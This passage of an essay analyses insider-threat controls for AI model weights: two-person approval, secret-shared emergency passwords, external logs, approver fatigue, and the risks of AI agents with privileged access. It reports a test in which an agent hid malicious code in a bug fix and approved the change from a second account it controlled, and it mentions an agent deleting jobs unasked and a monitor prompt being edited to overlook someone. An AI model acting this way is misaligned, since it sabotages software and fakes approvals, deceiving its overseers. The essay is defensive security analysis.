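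The company then requires a second administrator to approve any change to the list. She can no longer add her accounts, but she can still take control alone by opening the vault and using the emergency password. The company would notice this only if it looked beyond the approval system.

Next, the company splits the password with a method called secret sharing. Software turns the password into five pieces, one for each administrator. Any two pieces are enough to rebuild it, but one piece alone reveals nothing. Every route now takes at least two people, and any of the ten possible pairs is enough. The company must replace the password after each emergency, because the person who typed it in may know all of it and could then act alone.

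Finally, the company sends a copy of its logs to someone outside the team whom the administrators cannot instruct. Two administrators can still read the weights, since logs only record what they do. But to also erase the evidence, they would need the help of a third person, the log keeper, unless they can reset the log keeper's password.

| Controls in place | Fewest people to read the weights | Fewest to read them and erase the record |
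|---|---|---|
| Two approvals to read; any administrator can edit the approver list | 1 | 1 |
| Two approvals to edit the list as well | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency password split, with two pieces needed | 2 | 2 |
| Logs also held outside the team | 2 | 3 |

The first number is always the smallest number of people needed for any one route. After the company had protected the approver list but before it split the emergency password, getting approval took two people, changing the list took two, and using the password took one, so the first number was 1. Requiring ten approvals to read the weights would not have raised it while one person could still use the password.

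A company could require three people's approval on every route, but that would make it easier for administrators to block legitimate actions. If an action needs k approvals from n administrators, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing or being away. Raising the requirement from two of five administrators to three of five reduces the number needed to block an action from four to three. If a company has two administrators and requires both to approve, either one can block an action, which is a version of the problem San Francisco had with Terry Childs.

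### Delay, deference and power at the top

The most common objection to requiring a second approval is that it takes time. If an alarm at 3 a.m. indicates that somebody is copying the weights and only one administrator answers the phone, waiting until morning for a second could be too late. Sharp copied more than 100 of Ubiquiti's code repositories in a single night.

A company can reduce this problem by letting one administrator suspend a suspicious account but requiring two to restore it or give anyone new access. An administrator can also abuse the power to remove access, as Rhyne did when he deleted 13 administrator accounts. A suspension by one person could therefore expire after an hour unless a colleague confirms it, and the software could prevent one person from suspending all the others.

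Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic also uses, reduce the harm from delay. If the weights took up one terabyte and the network let out only 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take more than nine days. These limits do not stop someone who can raise them or carry the weights out on a disk.

Approvers may also agree too easily. In 1998, operators redirected eight of the internet's root servers because Jon Postel asked them to. At an AI company, a colleague who receives 40 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them closely, and a new employee may not want to question the engineer who designed the system. If one of two required approvers always says yes, the other can act alone.

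Requiring a business justification helps only if the approver can check it. Snowden gave the administrator who questioned him a reason that fitted his job. Reducing the number of requests may work better, because each one would stand out. In 2024, Anthropic planned tools that would let researchers work with models without direct access to the weights, which would make a request for direct access unusual. A company could also submit a few test requests that should be rejected and count how many its staff approve.

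A third drawback of tighter controls is that they take away some of administrators' ability to refuse, stall or warn the public on their own. At the Treasury, career staff could not veto DOGE's access, but they imposed conditions that limited it. If tighter controls leave executives free to replace approvers, power moves from the administrators to the people above them.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their work instead. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems that an insider has trained to have secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models. They recommend strong security, audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that bar even the developer's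 own leaders from such uses.

On this view, an administrator's ability to refuse orders protects people outside the company as well as threatening its owner. The protection is unreliable because it depends on who holds the job, and an administrator who can refuse a dangerous order can also steal the weights. I think it would be better to keep the two-person rule and choose approvers who answer to different people. A chief executive would find it harder to control an administrator and a board appointee than two administrators from the same team.

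Anthropic applies a similar idea to its written policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can propose changes, but the board must approve them. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report that concerns the responsible official. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports. Until July 2026, the company had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive. The change improves secrecy but leaves fewer people able to object. Because these arrangements govern documents, they limit an executive's control over the systems only if the software's access rules also require somebody outside the executive's authority to take part.

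### AI agents with privileged access

The count of five administrators also assumes that only people administer the systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 AI agents running at once. That figure does not show how many had privileged access, and many were presumably doing ordinary tasks with limited permissions. But no team of human approvers could read everything that so many agents do, so the agents' initial permissions matter more than those of a similar number of people would.

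Agents can defeat a two-person rule that checks only for two separate accounts. If an employee runs two agents with their own accounts, one can request access and the other can approve it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw an agent do something similar in July 2026. The institute had removed the models' normal safeguards and connected them to the internet for a cybersecurity test, according to ai.rud.is. One agent offered an outside software project a real bug fix that hid malicious code, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

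This was the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. The test is little guide to how often an agent with its safeguards on would try the same thing, but it shows that approval from another account is weak evidence that another person has judged the request. Companies could require a human with a hardware key to approve any change to access rules, and refuse to count two approvals from agents that answer to the same employee.

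Agents also complicate the idea of a smallest sufficient group, because they can cause damage that nobody intends. On Anthropic's cluster, nobody asked for the other jobs to be deleted. A company therefore has to consider what an agent could reach by mistake, or in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, as well as what its user could make it do. An agent that inherits all the permissions of the administrator who started it may be able to reach everything that administrator can. Giving each agent a temporary account with only the permissions its task needs would limit the damage.

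AI agents may be better administrators than people in some respects. They don't resent being reassigned or leave with a password, and a company can log every command they run. But they might carry out an order that a human administrator would refuse, and whoever controls their instructions controls thousands of them at once. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind its safety assessments, the company will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

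The same problem affects Anthropic's plan to have AI search its records for misconduct. An administrator who could edit the monitor's prompt might tell it to ignore one person's activity, just as somebody at xAI told Grok to ignore certain sources. The prompt in effect controls access to everything the monitor protects, so changing it should require at least as many people as reading the model weights does.
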